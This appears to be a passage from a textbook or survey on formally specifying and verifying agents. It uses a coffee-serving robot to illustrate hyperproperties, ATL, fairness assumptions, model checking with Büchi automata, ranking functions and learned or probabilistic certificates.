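Other commitments concern how an agent's runs relate to each other. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of runs. Since a system is a set of runs, a hyperproperty is in effect a set of acceptable systems. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty that contains every system whose runs all lie in P.

One example is a requirement that the average response time over all runs be under a second. It can't be judged one run at a time, because a slow run is acceptable if enough fast ones make up for it. Requiring the average on each run to be under a second would be an ordinary property. The specifier also has to define the average over all runs, since an infinite set of response times may not have one.

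Another example is non-interference, a confidentiality property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that removing the commands of users with high clearance does not change what users with low clearance observe. Suppose Sue's coffee habits are confidential and Bill observes only his own requests and turns. A simple version of non-interference requires that for every run there is another on which Sue never asks and Bill observes exactly the same things.

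Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for such requirements. It puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula and labels each proposition with the run it refers to. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for this version of non-interference, which for Sue and Bill becomes

∀π ∃π′ G(¬request(Sue, π′) ∧ (request(Bill, π) ↔ request(Bill, π′)) ∧ (select(Bill, π) ↔ select(Bill, π′))).

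The formula compares the two runs position by position, so it assumes that Bill can count steps. If Sue and Bill are the only people in the office, the coffee robot violates the formula. When Sue asks just before Bill, the robot selects her request, picks up her coffee and delivers it before turning to Bill. He therefore waits three steps longer than on a run without Sue, where the idle robot would have selected his request at once.

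If Ann works there too, the robot satisfies the formula, because replacing Sue's requests with Ann's in any run doesn't change what Bill observes. But if Ann then leaves, the robot can produce only some of its earlier runs and violates the formula again. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but a programmer who narrows it to always output the secret bit creates a leak.

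Clarkson and Schneider also generalise the safety–liveness theorem. Their observer can restart the agent, and so collects a finite set of prefixes instead of one.

- A hyperproperty is a **safety hyperproperty** if every system that violates it can produce some finite set of prefixes such that every system able to produce them all also violates it.
- A hyperproperty is a **liveness hyperproperty** if every finite set of prefixes can be extended to a system that satisfies it.

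Every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. The limit on the average over all runs is a liveness hyperproperty, because adding a run with many quick responses can always bring the average down. The requirement about Sue and Bill is also a liveness hyperproperty, because the missing matching run can always be added. The requirement that runs with the same public input look the same to the public is a safety hyperproperty, because two prefixes can refute it.

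If every violation of a safety hyperproperty can be shown with at most k runs, a prover can place k copies of the agent side by side and prove an ordinary invariant of the combination. Some safety hyperproperties have no such k. One example is the requirement that the agent's runs together never reveal every piece of a secret, however many pieces it is split into. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete proof method for safety hyperproperties in general, or for liveness hyperproperties.

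### Checking and monitoring hyperproperties

For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds. The memory it needs depends heavily on how often the formula switches between ∀ and ∃. According to Finkbeiner's survey *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021), checking a fixed formula without switches takes logarithmic memory in the size of the system on a nondeterministic machine. One switch raises this to polynomial memory, and each further switch adds another exponential. The survey also reports that checking remains decidable if we extend HyperLTL with quantifiers over propositions or with branching time, but not with both.

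Most published benchmarks have at most one switch, according to *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026), but even these can strain a tool that lists every state. One benchmark, a small program with three threads and a secret three-bit PIN, has 9,342 states. Pacheco's tool reduced them to 731 and found a run on which the PIN affects the public result. Tools that search only up to a fixed number of steps can handle larger systems when a short counterexample exists, but they cannot in general prove that no counterexample exists.

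Monitoring is harder still, because an observer comparing runs needs several copies of the agent or records of separate sessions. Even then, *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) explains that formulas that switch between ∀ and ∃ over observed runs generally cannot be monitored without further knowledge of the system. Suppose a monitor sees Bill wait three extra steps after Sue asks. It cannot report a leak, because the next run might show the same delay without Sue asking, nor can it declare the robot safe, because some later run might have no match.

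Chalupa and colleagues address this with a *generator*, a function that constructs runs for the monitor to compare with the observed ones. If the generator covers all the robot's possible runs without Sue, and none matches what Bill observed, the monitor can report a violation. Building the generator requires knowledge of the robot, such as its program.

A specification can also express confidentiality by referring to knowledge directly. Bollig uses an operator K, where Kφ means that an observer knows φ because φ is true on every run consistent with the observations so far. "Bill never knows that Sue has asked" then becomes G ¬K(Sue has asked). An unnegated K inside F expresses the opposite kind of commitment, for example that whenever the coffee machine breaks, the technician eventually knows.

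### What an agent can ensure

AG EF *empty* leaves open who has to act for the queue to become empty. The coffee robot satisfies the formula only because the office might cooperate. A stronger commitment is that the robot can empty the queue whatever the office does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, can express this:

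AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F *empty*.

In ATL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at a state if the agents in the group C have strategies that make φ true on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. A strategy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what has happened so far. (Claßen and Lakemeyer write the same double brackets around a program, with a different meaning.) CTL's quantifiers are the two extreme cases, where A corresponds to the empty group and E to the group of all agents, including the environment.

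If the queue has at least two places, the formula is false for the coffee robot, because the office can keep the queue busy forever whatever the robot does. But the robot can ensure that Sue gets a turn whenever she has a request in the queue by following its usual program.

The robot may be able to ensure an outcome but never do so. For example, if its program tells it to wait forever, it still has the ability to serve Sue, as long as selecting a request is among its possible actions. A model used to check ability therefore has to include choices that the robot's current program never makes. Finding a suitable strategy is a game between the agent and its environment, and the same idea underlies the automatic construction of agents.

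### Ordinary properties that LTL cannot express

LTL cannot express some sets of runs that even a very simple machine can recognise. The standard example is "p holds at every even position", where p might mean that a sensor is on. The obvious formula, p ∧ G(p → X X p), is too strict because if the sensor is also on at position 1, the formula requires it to be on at every later odd position.

Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that no LTL formula expresses the commitment. Consider runs on which p holds at every position except m, counting from 0. Wolper showed that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such runs with m > n. But such a run violates the commitment exactly when m is even, so of the runs with m = n + 1 and m = n + 2, one violates it and the other satisfies it. The formula has the same truth value on both, so it cannot express the commitment.

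A Büchi automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It alternates between them and gets stuck if p is false when it is in "even". Another option is to add quantifiers over propositions to LTL, which gives a logic called QPTL. The commitment then becomes

∃e (e ∧ G((e ↔ X ¬e) ∧ (e → p))),

where e is an invented proposition that is true at exactly the even positions. Finkbeiner's survey notes that QPTL can express every property that Büchi automata can recognise. A designer can also avoid the richer logic by adding a clock bit e to the agent's state, after which G(e → p) is enough.

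Automata also cannot recognise every property. Clarkson and Schneider mention the property whose only member is the run pqppqqpppqqq…, where p and q are states. No Büchi automaton recognises it, because every Büchi automaton that accepts anything accepts some run that eventually repeats a finite cycle forever, and this run never does.

To specify "Each person who asks gets a turn" for an office with a fixed list of ten people, the specifier can join ten LTL formulas with "and". If anyone might walk in, no finite list is long enough, and the formula needs a variable for people, as in ∀p G(request(p) → F select(p)). Claßen and Lakemeyer's logic for Golog programs has such variables. The order of quantifiers and temporal operators then matters. G ∃p waiting(p) means that somebody is always waiting, though not necessarily the same person, while ∃p G waiting(p) means that one particular person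 waits forever.

### Choosing a formalism

A specifier can begin by looking for a single run that breaks the commitment, whatever other runs the agent has. If every violation involves such a run, the commitment is an ordinary property and LTL is the first logic to try. Otherwise, the commitment depends on what else the agent could do, and its wording usually indicates what kind of comparison it needs. The word "can" needs particular care, because "the robot can always empty its queue" might mean that this remains possible with the office's help or that the robot can ensure it alone. The coffee robot satisfies only the first, weaker reading.

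| Wording | Weakest suitable formalism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "always", "never", "eventually", "until" | LTL | G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)) |
| "at every second step" | Büchi automata or QPTL | ∃e (e ∧ G((e ↔ X ¬e) ∧ (e → p))) |
| "each person who asks", with no fixed list of people | temporal logic with variables for objects | ∀p G(request(p) → F select(p)) |
| "it always remains possible to" | CTL | AG EF *empty* |
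| "can ensure, whatever others do" | ATL | AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F *empty* |
| "looks the same whether or not" | HyperLTL | for every run, a run without Sue that looks the same to Bill |
| "on average over all runs" | a hyperproperty defined with arithmetic | the average response time over all runs is under a second |

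## Fairness: what may be assumed about scheduling and the environment

If the queue has no limit, the proof that Sue gets her turn fails, because people in the office could keep sending requests forever while the robot never moves. Nobody expects this in a real office, because the robot can move while requests are still arriving. The model allows it because it specifies only which actions can come next, without requiring any particular one to happen eventually.

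Most liveness commitments fail at first for reasons of this kind. Engineers therefore add an assumption that excludes some of the model's runs, and check the commitment on the rest. If LTL can express both, the claim has the form assumption → commitment. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) distinguishes two uses of such an assumption. In a specification, it is an instruction to whoever builds the system. When used in verification, it is a belief about how the system behaves, and the resulting guarantee holds only if that belief is correct.

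The weakest assumption in common use is *progress*, which means that a system that can take a step eventually takes one. Without it, the program x := 1; y := 3 may stop after its first assignment, so we cannot prove that y ever becomes 3. LTL has progress built in because its formulas describe only infinite runs. For agents with an environment, van Glabbeek and Höfner call an action *blocking* if it needs the environment's participation, and they assume progress only when some non-blocking action is possible.

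The modeller decides which actions are blocking. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (Spronck, Luttik and Willemse, 2024) gives the example of a coffee machine, where ordering is blocking if there might be no next customer, and brewing is also blocking if the modeller wants to allow for a broken machine. For the coffee robot, requestCoffee is blocking, so nobody has to ask. De Giacomo and colleagues assume slightly more about their office, with an axiom that every execution keeps reaching moments at which somebody *may* ask.

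### Weak and strong fairness

Fairness assumptions exclude runs that neglect a possible step forever. They apply to a *task*, a set of steps that count as equivalent, such as all steps by the robot or all selections of a request from Sue. A task T is enabled at a position if one of its steps can come next. For the robot, this means that the action's precondition holds and the program has reached that action. The two standard assumptions are:

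- **Weak fairness** toward T: F G enabled(T) → G F occurs(T). If T is enabled at every position from some point on, it occurs infinitely often.
- **Strong fairness** toward T: G F enabled(T) → G F occurs(T). If T is enabled infinitely often, it occurs infinitely often, even if it is repeatedly disabled in between.

A task that is permanently enabled is also enabled infinitely often, so strong fairness implies weak fairness. In Manna and Pnueli's classification, weak fairness is a recurrence property, because it is equivalent to G F(¬enabled(T) ∨ occurs(T)). Strong fairness in general belongs only to the larger class of reactivity properties.

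Both assumptions depend on how the modeller divides steps into tasks. Van Glabbeek and Höfner compare six divisions from the literature, each with a weak and a strong version. If all the robot's steps form a single task, a robot that serves only Bill counts as fair.

In Spronck and colleagues' coffee machine example, a customer who has ordered can switch forever between card mode and cash mode without paying. Card payment is possible only in card mode, so weak fairness toward each kind of action permits this run, but strong fairness excludes it. The machine can also brew forever for a single order. Even strong fairness toward *brew* permits this, because the action occurs infinitely often. *Brew* covers both making another cup and making the last one, so the modeller would have to treat making the last cup as a separate task to exclude the run.

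### Four policies for the coffee queue

How much fairness the robot needs depends on its queue. In every case below, the commitment is G(request(p) → F select(p)) for every person p, and the robot runs the same loop. Only the length of the queue and how the next request is chosen change. A bounded queue has at least two places.

| Which request comes next | Places | Assumption that suffices | Reason |
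|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest | k | none beyond progress | A full queue blocks new requests, so the robot has to move. |
| The oldest | unlimited | weak fairness toward the robot's steps | The office could otherwise send requests forever. The robot always has a possible step, so weak fairness makes it move. |
| Any | k | strong fairness toward each person's selection | The robot can keep choosing Bill. It cannot select Sue during his deliveries, so weak fairness requires nothing. |
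| The newest | k | no fairness toward the robot's actions | Bill can ask again during every delivery, so that Sue's request is never the newest when the robot chooses. |

The first policy is the original one. De Giacomo and colleagues credit the queue with "a fair serving policy", and neither they nor Claßen and Lakemeyer need a fairness assumption. The reason is partly the order of service and equally the limit, and it also matters that people in the office only make requests. Adding a harmless detail to the model can make a fairness assumption necessary. If people can also open and close a door at any time, there is a run in which the door opens and closes forever while the robot stands still in front of a full queue.

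With an unlimited queue, weak fairness guarantees that the robot keeps taking steps, and a simpler measure completes the proof. Let a again be the number of requests ahead of Sue's and c the number of actions left in the current round. Each step by the robot lowers 3a + c by one, and new requests leave it unchanged. When 3a + c reaches zero, the robot next selects Sue's request. This limits the number of steps the robot takes before selecting her request, but not the number of requests that may arrive between those steps, so the earlier limit of 598 actions has no equivalent here.

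The third policy needs strong fairness only because serving someone takes several actions. If the robot served each person in a single action, it would always be ready to choose. Selecting Sue would then stay enabled from the moment she asked, and weak fairness would suffice. Van Glabbeek and Höfner consider it a general drawback of weak fairness that a guarantee can disappear when a modeller splits one action into two, although the real system has not changed.

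Strong fairness can also demand too much. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. Customers at the third window go home when they get tired of waiting, and they may be there only while the clerk is busy elsewhere. In that case, there are customers at the window infinitely often, but they never get served. Whether this violates strong fairness depends on exactly when they come and go, but a manager might reasonably find the rotation good enough.

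The paper therefore proposes *strong weak fairness*, which protects only those who wait without interruption and whom the clerk could serve infinitely often. This would be enough for Sue, because her request never leaves the queue by itself. It also takes less memory to implement than strong fairness. Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson showed in 1983 that a strongly fair scheduler for n windows needs at least n! memory states, while n are enough for a weakly fair one. For ten windows, a strongly fair scheduler needs at least 3,628,800 states, while a weakly fair one can work with ten.

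Suppose that under the fourth policy, Sue asks and Bill asks just after her. The robot selects Bill's request because it is newer. Bill asks again while the robot is carrying his cup, and this repeats forever. Selecting Sue's request was enabled only in the moment before Bill's first request, so strong fairness doesn't require the robot to select it. The robot takes infinitely often every action that is enabled infinitely often, so the run is strongly fair, and we need an assumption about Bill's timing to exclude it.

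### Justness

Van Glabbeek and Höfner object to assuming fairness by default. A fairness assumption amounts to the belief that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and they see "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe" to support it. In their example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can always either answer or do something else. Every fairness assumption they survey implies that Alice eventually answers, even though she may not want to talk to him.

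Their alternative is *justness*. If a step is possible, then eventually either it occurs or another step uses something it needs. Suppose Alice and Bob talk on the phone in London forever, while Cateline wants to eat a croissant in Paris. Progress alone permits a run in which she never eats, since the phone calls keep the system moving. Justness excludes that run because the calls use nothing she needs to eat the croissant. It does not force Alice to answer Bob, because her other activities also need her.

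The objection is strongest when fairness is an assumption about someone else's behaviour. Van Glabbeek and Höfner themselves accept such an assumption for communication protocols that resend lost messages, since no such protocol can work if the channel loses every message. When fairness is a requirement on a scheduler, a developer can write a scheduler that meets it. Strong fairness toward each selection is therefore reasonable for the third policy, as long as someone programs the robot to choose fairly, but no programmer can make Bill's timing fair under the fourth.

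Under the second policy, justness is enough to make the robot pick up and deliver coffee, since new requests do not interfere with either. It may not be enough to make the robot select a request, because the robot has to read the queue to do so. If a new request can lock the queue while it arrives, an endless stream of requests could lock the robot out, and justness would permit that. Weak fairness would rule it out, even if no one had checked how the queue works.

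Real algorithms have the same problem. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Spronck, 2026) checks more than a dozen algorithms that let several threads share a resource, each under six models of the memory. Peterson's algorithm, which handles two threads, guarantees each thread its turn if reads and writes behave as if they happened one at a time and a read cannot delay a write. If reads can delay writes, both threads can get stuck. One thread rereads a variable until the other changes it, and the rereading blocks that change forever. The write remains enabled in the model throughout, so assuming weak fairness would have excluded the stall and the algorithm would have passed.

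They also found that when the hardware lets reads delay writes, none of the algorithms they checked guarantees that even one waiting thread enters its critical section.

### Machine closure

An assumption can also go wrong by forbidding something that the program can do. Suppose the coffee machine can break for good, after which the robot can only wait. Someone assumes that if Sue waits forever, the robot eventually selects her request: G(G waiting(Sue) → F select(Sue)). This is a liveness property and looks like a fairness assumption. But if the machine breaks while Sue is waiting and after the robot has selected Bill's request, the robot never returns to the top of its loop, so no continuation of that prefix satisfies the assumption. The assumption therefore rules out the machine breaking at such a moment, which is a safety constraint that nobody has guaranteed.

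The test for this mistake is *machine closure*, Lamport's name for what Krzysztof Apt, Nissim Francez and Shmuel Katz called *feasibility*. An assumption passes if the program can continue every prefix it can produce in a way that satisfies the assumption. This is the definition of liveness, restricted to what this program can do. Strong fairness toward selecting Sue passes in the example because her selection is never enabled again after the breakdown, so the assumption requires nothing.

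Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that weak and strong fairness always pass if at most countably many tasks are enabled in each state. With finitely many tasks, the proof is a simple scheduler that can take over after any prefix:

1. Add every task that is currently enabled to the end of a list.
2. Find the first entry on the list whose task is currently enabled, take a step from that task, and cross out the entry.
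3. Repeat.

Each entry in the list has only finitely many entries ahead of it. A task that is enabled infinitely often keeps joining the list, so it must get its turn infinitely often.

The restriction to countably many tasks is necessary. Suppose a program writes 0 or 1 at each numbered step, and every set of these possible writes is a task. For any run, the writes it does not make form a task that is always enabled but never occurs. The fairness assumption therefore excludes every run.

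The scheduler in the proof controls everything, including the office, so machine closure shows that a fair continuation exists but not that the robot can bring it about. An automatically constructed agent may even be able to make the assumption it relies on false.

### Large sets of runs and probability one

Machine closure has the same defect that bothered Plotkin about liveness, since two assumptions can each be machine closed and still contradict each other, as F G *empty* and F G ¬*empty* do for the coffee robot. *Defining Fairness in Reactive and Concurrent Systems* (Hagen Völzer and Daniele Varacca, 2012) gives a stricter definition, which requires a fairness assumption to hold on a topologically *large* set of the program's runs.

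A set of runs is *nowhere dense* if every prefix can be extended to a longer one that has no continuation in the set. A *meagre* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a *large* set is the complement of a meagre set. *Stochastic Timed Automata* (2014) explains that density alone is a poor notion of "most runs" because a dense set can have a dense complement. The rational numbers, for example, are dense in the real numbers but meagre.

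Strong fairness toward a task T is large in this sense. A run is unfair if T is enabled infinitely often but never occurs after some position n. For a fixed n, any prefix can be extended past n. If T can still become enabled, the prefix can be extended further until T is enabled and then occurs. Otherwise, T is enabled only finitely often on every continuation. In both cases, no continuation of the extended prefix is unfair for this n, so the runs that are unfair for this n form a nowhere dense set. The set of all unfair runs is the union of these sets over countably many values of n, so it is meagre.

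The intersection of countably many large sets is large, and a large set of a program's runs is always dense. Countably many assumptions of this kind therefore never contradict each other, and together they remain machine closed, which answers Plotkin's complaint.

Largeness can also be described using the Banach–Mazur game. Two players build a run by taking turns adding any finite number of steps that the program allows. A set is large exactly if the second player can always ensure that the finished run belongs to it. The second player cannot ensure F G *empty*, because the first can add a new request on every turn, or F G ¬*empty*, because the first can empty the queue on every turn. Under the fourth policy, the second player can ensure that Sue always gets her coffee by letting the robot work through the whole queue before anyone else asks. The runs that keep the commitment to Sue therefore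 form a large set, although strong fairness toward the robot's actions does not guarantee that the commitment is kept.

The result is the same here if we use probability. *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (2013) reports that Varacca and Völzer proved that, in a system with finitely many states, a property that a Büchi automaton can recognise holds on a large set of runs if and only if it holds with probability one. The exact probabilities do not matter, as long as those of the possible next steps never fall below some fixed positive number. If Bill's timing is random in this sense, he will eventually ask too late, and the robot will select Sue's request. The theorem does not apply if he watches the robot and times his requests accordingly.

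Even in a finite system, strong fairness toward each person's selection can guarantee less than random choice achieves with probability one. Suppose Sue and Bill always have requests waiting under the third policy. A robot that strictly alternates between them is strongly fair to both but never selects Sue twice in a row, whereas a robot that chose at random would eventually select her twice in a row with probability one. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar distinction from planning, where the two kinds of fairness agree on goals of reaching a state but can differ on goals that unfold over time.

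In infinite systems, a set of runs can be large without having probability one. Suppose the fourth policy has an unlimited queue, and the next action is equally likely to be a new request or a step by the robot. On average, three requests then arrive while the robot takes the three steps it needs to serve one. The queue tends to grow on top of Sue's request, and with positive probability the robot never reaches it. The set of runs on which she gets her coffee is still large, because the second player can always empty the queue.

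Fairness is harder to define for a robot that moves through continuous space, because the robot has probability zero of landing on any exact position. Requiring it to reach every possible position infinitely often would exclude every run. Nazeri and colleagues instead require that if a small ball of positions lies entirely within the set of possible next positions infinitely often, the robot lands in that ball infinitely often. They prove that systems with a suitable random disturbance at each step meet this condition with probability one, whatever the controller does. Any guarantee that follows from the condition therefore also holds with probability one in these systems. Some guarantees that hold with probability one don't follow from it, because they depend on the disturbance pushing more strongly in one direction, and the condition doesn't take that strength into account.

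### A correct proof and a stalled agent

A proof remains valid when its fairness assumption is false, but its conclusion may not hold for the actual system. Suppose a developer verifies the third policy under strong fairness, and a programmer then implements "any waiting request" as "the request from the nearest office". Sue sits at the end of the corridor, and someone closer is always waiting, so her request is never served. Because the assumption is machine closed, every log is the beginning of some fair run of the verified model, however long Sue has waited, so logs can't show that the assumption is false. The developer has to examine the scheduler itself, or replace the assumption with one that includes a deadline, so that a log can show a violation. Finitary fairness is not enough for that, because it requires only that some bound on the delay exist, without saying what the bound is.

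Van Glabbeek and colleagues describe a stall of this kind in Dekker's algorithm, another method for two threads to share a resource. An earlier analysis had found a finite limit on how often one thread can overtake the other, and concluded that neither can starve. But on memory where a read during a write may return either the old value or the new one, the following can happen:

1. Thread 0 finishes with the resource and begins to withdraw its claim.
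2. Thread 1 reads the new value, uses the resource and passes the turn to thread 0.
3. Thread 1 asks again, but this time reads the old value. It concludes that thread 0 still wants the resource, and waits for thread 0 to pass the turn back.
4. Thread 0 completes its withdrawal and never asks again.

Thread 1 waits forever, although thread 0 has overtaken it only once. Van Glabbeek and colleagues found this execution because their model allows a thread to stop requesting turns. They would have missed it if they had assumed that every thread always requests another.

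## Checking an agent with finitely many states

If a model of an agent has finitely many states, a computer can decide whether every run satisfies an LTL formula, even though the runs are infinite. This is called *model checking*. It is possible because an infinite run through finitely many states must revisit some of them, so a question about infinite runs becomes a question about cycles in a finite graph.

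### From a formula to a cycle

The standard method for LTL comes from Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper, and Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* explains it in terms of Büchi automata. Here are the method's steps for the formula G(request → F select). For now, request means that a request has arrived from anyone, and select means that the robot has selected anyone's request.

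1. *Negate the formula.* The result is F(request ∧ G ¬select): at some point a request arrives, and the robot never selects anything again.
2. *Turn the negation into a Büchi automaton.* Two states are enough, *searching* and *committed*, and only *committed* is accepting. In *searching*, the automaton can read any action and stay where it is. When it reads a request, it can also move to *committed*. There it can read anything except a selection, which leaves it stuck.
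3. *Combine the automaton with the agent.* Each state of the combination is a pair, consisting of a state of the agent and a state of the automaton. Both move on the same action.
4. *Search for a cycle.* It must be reachable from the start and contain a pair whose automaton state is accepting. If there is such a cycle, the agent violates the original formula. If there is none, the agent satisfies it.

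A run that violates the formula lets the combination visit accepting pairs infinitely often. There are only finitely many pairs, so it visits one of them twice, and the steps in between form a cycle. Conversely, if the agent repeats such a cycle forever, its run violates the formula. Every violated formula therefore has a counterexample that is a *lasso*, a finite path from the start followed by a cycle that repeats forever. A lasso describes an infinite run in finite space, so it can demonstrate the violation of a liveness property, which no finite prefix of a run can do.

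Negating the formula before building the automaton adds only one symbol. If we instead built an automaton for the formula itself, testing whether it accepts all the agent's runs would require its complement. The automaton can already be exponentially larger than the formula, and complementing it can add a second exponential.

The automaton also has to be nondeterministic, as it is when it leaves *searching*. Suppose a deterministic automaton accepted exactly the runs on which selections eventually stop. On a run without selections, it would have to reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If we then inserted a selection and continued without any more, it would have to reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever gives a run with infinitely many selections, which the automaton wrongly accepts.

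### The coffee robot in nine states

Suppose the robot's queue has two places. The robot can be at the top of its loop (T), about to pick up coffee (P) or about to deliver it (D), and the queue can hold 0, 1 or 2 requests, so there are nine states. The model doesn't need a separate variable for whether the robot is holding coffee, because the robot holds coffee exactly when it is at D.

| | Queue length 0 | Queue length 1 | Queue length 2 |
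|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | wait → T0; request → T1 | select → P0; request → T2 | select → P1 |
| **P** | pickup → D0; request → P1 | pickup → D1; request → P2 | pickup → D2 |
| **D** | deliver → T0; request → D1 | deliver → T1; request → D2 | deliver → T2 |

If we remove the two selections, the robot can still move from P to D and from D to T, but it can't get back to P, and the queue can only grow. The only remaining cycle is waiting at T0 with an empty queue.

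The robot can wait forever in T0, the starting state, so it is possible that no request is ever selected. An LTL model checker finds this run if we use it to check F select. The formula fails, with this run as the counterexample.

To answer the other question, whether every request is eventually selected, we combine the nine states with the automaton above. The combination can reach fifteen pairs, nine with *searching* and six with *committed*. The automaton only enters *committed* when a request arrives, so the queue is never empty there, and the robot can't wait. From any of these six pairs, the robot reaches T2 in at most three actions, and its only action there is a selection. No cycle passes through *committed*, so the robot satisfies G(request → F select).

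However, this formula only guarantees that after Sue asks, *somebody's* request is selected. The nine-state model doesn't record who is in the queue. To check G(request(Sue) → F select(Sue)), we can record for each occupied place whether the request is Sue's. This gives seven possible queues instead of three, and 21 states. A violation would need a cycle during which Sue's request stays in the queue. The cycle would have to contain a selection, since the only cycle without one has an empty queue. But every selection of someone else's request moves Sue's forward, and nothing moves it back, so there is no such cycle. The robot handles everyone's requests by the same rules, so the same holds for every person.

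Even the 21-state model doesn't record who ordered the cup the robot is carrying, so we can't use it to check whether Sue's coffee goes to Bill. With ten people in the office, recording every name in the queue and the person being served takes 2,331 states. With a hundred places in the queue, more than 10¹⁰⁰ queues are possible, but 303 states are enough if we record only the number of requests. Claßen and Lakemeyer make the same abstraction with first-order formulas that describe a queue's length without naming anyone in it.

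### What the search costs

According to Vardi, checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the agent's size multiplied by a factor that can be exponential in the formula's length. For a fixed agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Vardi considers the time acceptable because specifications are usually short. The number of states is usually the bigger obstacle, since it can double with each yes-or-no variable added to the model.

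Checking a CTL formula takes less time, proportional to the number of states and transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The algorithm works outwards from the innermost part of the formula and finds all the states where each part is true. For example, to find the states from which some run never makes another selection, it starts with all nine states and repeatedly deletes every state from which no action other than a selection leads to a remaining state. The first round deletes T2, the second T1 and D2, the third D1 and P2, and the fourth P1. The fifth deletes nothing, leaving T0, P0 and D0, which are exactly the states with an empty queue.

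A *fixpoint* is a set that an operation leaves unchanged. This one is the greatest, because we started with all the states and deleted only what we had to. For "eventually", the algorithm starts with the states where the good thing has happened and works backwards, adding states until it reaches the least fixpoint.

### Ranking functions

If the state space is too large to search, we can still prove a liveness property by giving every pair a number that shows why no accepting cycle exists. A *ranking function* V for the combination of an agent and the automaton for the negated formula satisfies two conditions for every transition from a pair (s, q) to a pair (s′, q′):

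- V(s, q) ≥ V(s′, q′).
- If q is accepting, then V(s, q) > V(s′, q′).

Like the measure in a liveness proof, V must be unable to fall forever. Since it falls at every visit to an accepting pair and never rises again, each run of the agent makes only finitely many such visits, so no run violates the formula. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) also requires V to be finite at the start, which makes it finite on every pair the agent can reach.

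The earlier proof that Sue gets her turn contains most of a ranking function. For a queue with 100 places, let V be 598 while the automaton is searching for a neglected request of Sue's. Once it has committed to one, let V be the measure from that proof, 6a + 2c + f, where a is the number of requests ahead of hers, c is the number of actions left in the round and f is the number of free places. This measure never exceeds 598. To verify the conditions, we only need to check how each kind of action changes a, c and f, however many queues there are.

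### Turning liveness into safety

We can also convert a liveness property into a safety property, so that a tool for proving invariants can handle it. *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021) describes Armin Biere's method for doing this, which relies on the fact that a finite system must terminate if none of its states ever occurs twice. For the robot, we can add a memory that saves a copy of one pair at an arbitrary moment and then records whether an accepting pair occurs. If the saved pair occurs again after an accepting pair has been recorded, there is a lasso. The requirement that this never happens is a safety property, and for finite systems it is equivalent to the original commitment. However, saving a copy can square the number of states.

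A system with infinitely many states can violate a commitment without ever repeating a state. A common remedy is to compare only a finite summary of each state, but this can produce false alarms. Suppose the summary records the length of an unlimited queue only as "none", "one" or "several". If Sue is fifth in line, the summary can repeat while the robot serves the people ahead of her, even though she is getting closer to her turn. If the safety check passes, the liveness property holds, but a failed check doesn't show that the property fails.

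In some systems, there is already a limit on how long "eventually" can take. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) concerns programs that tell a group of computers which of them have crashed. One requirement is that a crashed computer is eventually suspected. To prove this, the study adds a counter for how long the computer has been down, which turns the requirement into a safety property about the counter.

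### Learned certificates

Finding a ranking function can take a lot of ingenuity, but checking one is much easier, so the method that finds it need not be reliable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a proof rule gives the conditions and any function that meets them is a *certificate* that the property holds.

In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained small neural networks as ranking functions for hardware designs. Their method runs the design and the automaton together from random states and trains a network until V meets the conditions on every observed transition. It then converts the network to integer arithmetic and gives it to a solver, which either finds a transition that breaks the conditions or proves that there is none. If the solver finds one, the method adds that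 transition to the data and continues training.

The worked example is a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again, and repeats forever. The property is that the buffer is full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. For the "full" part, V counts down from 14 to 1 over one round of filling and emptying, reaching 1 when the buffer is full. V then returns to 14, which doesn't break the conditions because the automaton state representing "the buffer is never full again" has no transition from a full buffer.

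The method solved 180 of 194 tasks derived from ten hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. The method solved none of the ten tasks for a video controller, because training got stuck before the network satisfied the conditions, while the better commercial tool solved all ten. A failed training run does not show whether the design is correct.

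An agent that acts at random needs a different kind of certificate. Suppose the robot's attempts to pick up a cup fail one time in ten. A failed attempt leaves 6a + 2c + f unchanged, so it is no longer a ranking function. But an attempted pickup lowers it by 1.8 on average, and every other action lowers it by at least 1. The robot therefore selects Sue's request with probability one. It takes at most 598 actions on average before doing so, but no fixed number of actions is certain to be enough.

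A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) gave the first supermartingale certificates for all the properties that Büchi automata can recognise, which include every LTL formula. These certificates prove that a property holds with probability one. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended them to claims such as "with probability at least 0.99", and gave an algorithm that searches for certificates for systems described by polynomial inequalities.

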